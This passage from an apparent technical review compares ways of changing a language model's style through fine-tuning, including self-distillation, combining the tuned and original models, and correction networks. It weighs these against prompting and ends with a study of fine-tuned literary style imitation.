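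Replay and penalties limit the damage from unfamiliar answers. Self-distillation avoids training on those answers directly. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced the version called SDFT, which an earlier section compared with well-tuned SFT. The teacher, the copy of the model that sees both the question x and the example answer c, has an instruction to write a response of its own. Training moves the student, the copy that sees only the question, towards the teacher by reducing

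KL( π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c) )

The two copies agree wherever seeing the example makes no difference to the next token, so the student learns nothing there. It learns only what the example changes about its answer, while ordinary SFT also teaches it the example's wording. The explanation in *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) is that the teacher's version keeps the example's content but stays within the range of text the model would naturally write.

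On a test of software tool use, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the examples with SFT. The teacher got every answer right, up from 42% without the examples, but this is less impressive because the examples contained the solutions.

The clearest case of a change in style harming quality involved Olmo 3 Think, which Shenfeld and colleagues trained on medical answers with no reasoning steps:

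| | Accuracy, % | Average length, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.2 | 4,612 |
| After SFT | 23.5 | 3,273 |
| After SDFT | 43.7 | 4,180 |

SFT taught the model to write less, and its accuracy fell. SDFT raised accuracy by 12.5 points using the same examples, so the training method caused the drop, not the content of the data. SDFT's advantage over both SFT and the original model on the study's three skills (chemistry questions, tool use and medicine) also held when the models had up to 128 attempts.

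Shenfeld and colleagues found that a student trained with SFT on the teacher's answers did better than one trained on the original examples but worse than one trained with SDFT. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for code, where SFT on the self-teacher's successful answers taught the model less than on-policy training and caused more forgetting. However, Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by performance on the new task, which can make SFT look more harmful than it needs to be.

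SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a model that can learn well from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Models trained with SDFT sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." although they had been given no text to refer to.

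SDFT struggled to make large changes to how a model writes, such as turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, and this is its most important limit for controlling style. Staying close to the model's own style protects its abilities but makes that style harder to replace. The method should suit changes of tone that the model can already make when shown an example, although Shenfeld and colleagues did not test tone.

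### Combining the tuned model with the original

A developer can also keep both models. In SFT-as-context, the tuned model answers first, and the original model then writes the final answer with that response in its prompt, under instructions to trust it unless it contains concrete errors. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested 19 pairs of models tuned for mathematics, code or nutrition. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

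| Test | Original | Tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Following instructions (mathematics models) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Replying in the user's language (nutrition models) | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Noticing that a message is not about food (nutrition models) | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

Tuning lowered general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. Much of that average comes from the two nutrition tests in the table, which each fell by more than 75 points. The average loss on the other nine general measures was 23.7 points. The two nutrition losses seem to have occurred because the models' tuned default behaviour spread to unrelated prompts. For example, one nutrition model replied to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate.

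The combination kept 92.0% of the gains from tuning and recovered 94.2% of the losses. It also handled requests that neither model could manage alone, such as estimating the nutrients in a meal described in another language and replying in that language, so one answer can use both the new skill and the old abilities. But the tuned model itself does not improve, and every request needs two models and two rounds of writing. Small original models also sometimes ignored instructions about format and gave only the final result. On mathematics problems with such instructions, the combined system followed them less well than the original model, by 7.5 points for 7-billion-parameter models and 1.8 points for 32-billion-parameter models.

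Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the tuned weights alone and attach a small correction network. It changes the model's final internal state h to

h + λ(x) · d

where d is the correction and λ(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. The gate should be near 1 for general requests and near 0 for requests in the specialist field. A second network generates the correction network's weights from a "fingerprint", the average difference between the tuned and original models' internal states on 150 general prompts. Having learned from repairs to nine tuned models, it can repair a model from a new field without further training.

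Repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of their specialist score. The detailed results imply that the tuned models already had about 82% of the general score before repair, so the repair closed only about three fifths of the gap. It recovered less on tasks that require writing. Llama-3.1-8B originally solved 36.6% of the HumanEval problems, then none after training to classify legal provisions, and 14.6% after repair. On several multiple-choice tests, the repaired models scored higher than the originals, probably because the correction networks learned from labelled general examples. These gains raise the average and partly hide what the repair failed to recover.

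Keeping the correction switched on for every prompt improved general ability but reduced specialist performance. The gate avoids this conflict by using different behaviour for different requests, which suits a specialist skill. If a developer wants the same tone in every answer, however, the gate has no such division between requests to use. With SFT-as-context, the original model writes the final text, so it would probably return to its own style. For tone, it seems more promising to reverse the order, with the original model writing the content and the tuned model restyling it, though neither study tested this.

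### Prompting or fine-tuning

The easiest way to control style while keeping the original model intact is to ask for the style in the prompt. OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* advises writing tests first, then improving the prompt, and fine-tuning only if the use case calls for it. The advantages it lists for fine-tuning are mostly practical. Training can use more examples than fit in a prompt, shorten later requests, keep private data out of them, and let a smaller, cheaper model do the job. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends the method for classification, nuanced translation, fixed formats and correcting failures to follow instructions. It suggests starting with 50 good examples and rethinking the task or the prompt if training on them has no effect.

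According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. The software company Tessl reports that OpenAI told developers by email that one reason was that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better. If so, prompting can now achieve some of what once required training. The decision is weak evidence about fine-tuning's effect on quality, though, since a company may close a product for commercial reasons, and developers can still fine-tune models whose weights are public.

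Prompts can lower quality too. In the earlier experiments on tone, an instruction to skip the pleasantries made answers much less thorough, and a request for warmth reduced some models' accuracy. A fair comparison with fine-tuning would also need both methods to change the style by the same amount, because a prompt that barely changes it will probably do little harm. URIAL, a fixed prompt, came close to tuned models on ordinary requests, but a style that is hard to describe or show in a few examples is a harder test.

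### When the default style is the fault

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested the imitation of literary style in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same task, with instructions and examples in the prompt. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Then 28 readers with creative-writing training and 516 other college-educated readers chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

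The study reports odds ratios, which can give an exaggerated impression here. A ratio of 8.16 for trained readers' choices on style corresponds to the tuned model winning 74% of comparisons. Converted in the same way, the approximate percentages of comparisons won by AI are:

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, closeness to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
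| Trained readers, quality of writing | 27 | 58 |
| Other readers, closeness to the author's style | 51 | 80 |
| Other readers, quality of writing | 57 | 70 |

For these readers, tuning improved both control and quality, probably because the default style was itself a fault. An AI detector identified 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the tuned ones, and trained readers had tended to dislike the prompted passages that the detector found most machine-like. Clichés and similar features explained only about 16% of that tendency, so the tuned models must have differed in other ways. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers after fine-tuning.

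The amount of text by an author made little difference to the results, and the median cost was $81 per author. For six of the 30 authors, the tuned model won on quality no more often than the prompted models had. The comparison also did not test prompting with today's models, which follow instructions better than the 2024 models it used.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested short passages, which cannot show whether a tuned model could sustain a plot over a whole novel. They measured preferences between individual passages, so their results also do not show how much the tuned models' passages differed from one another, or whether the models lost ability in mathematics or code. A lack of variety would matter for a model that only writes fiction, though losing ability in mathematics hardly would.
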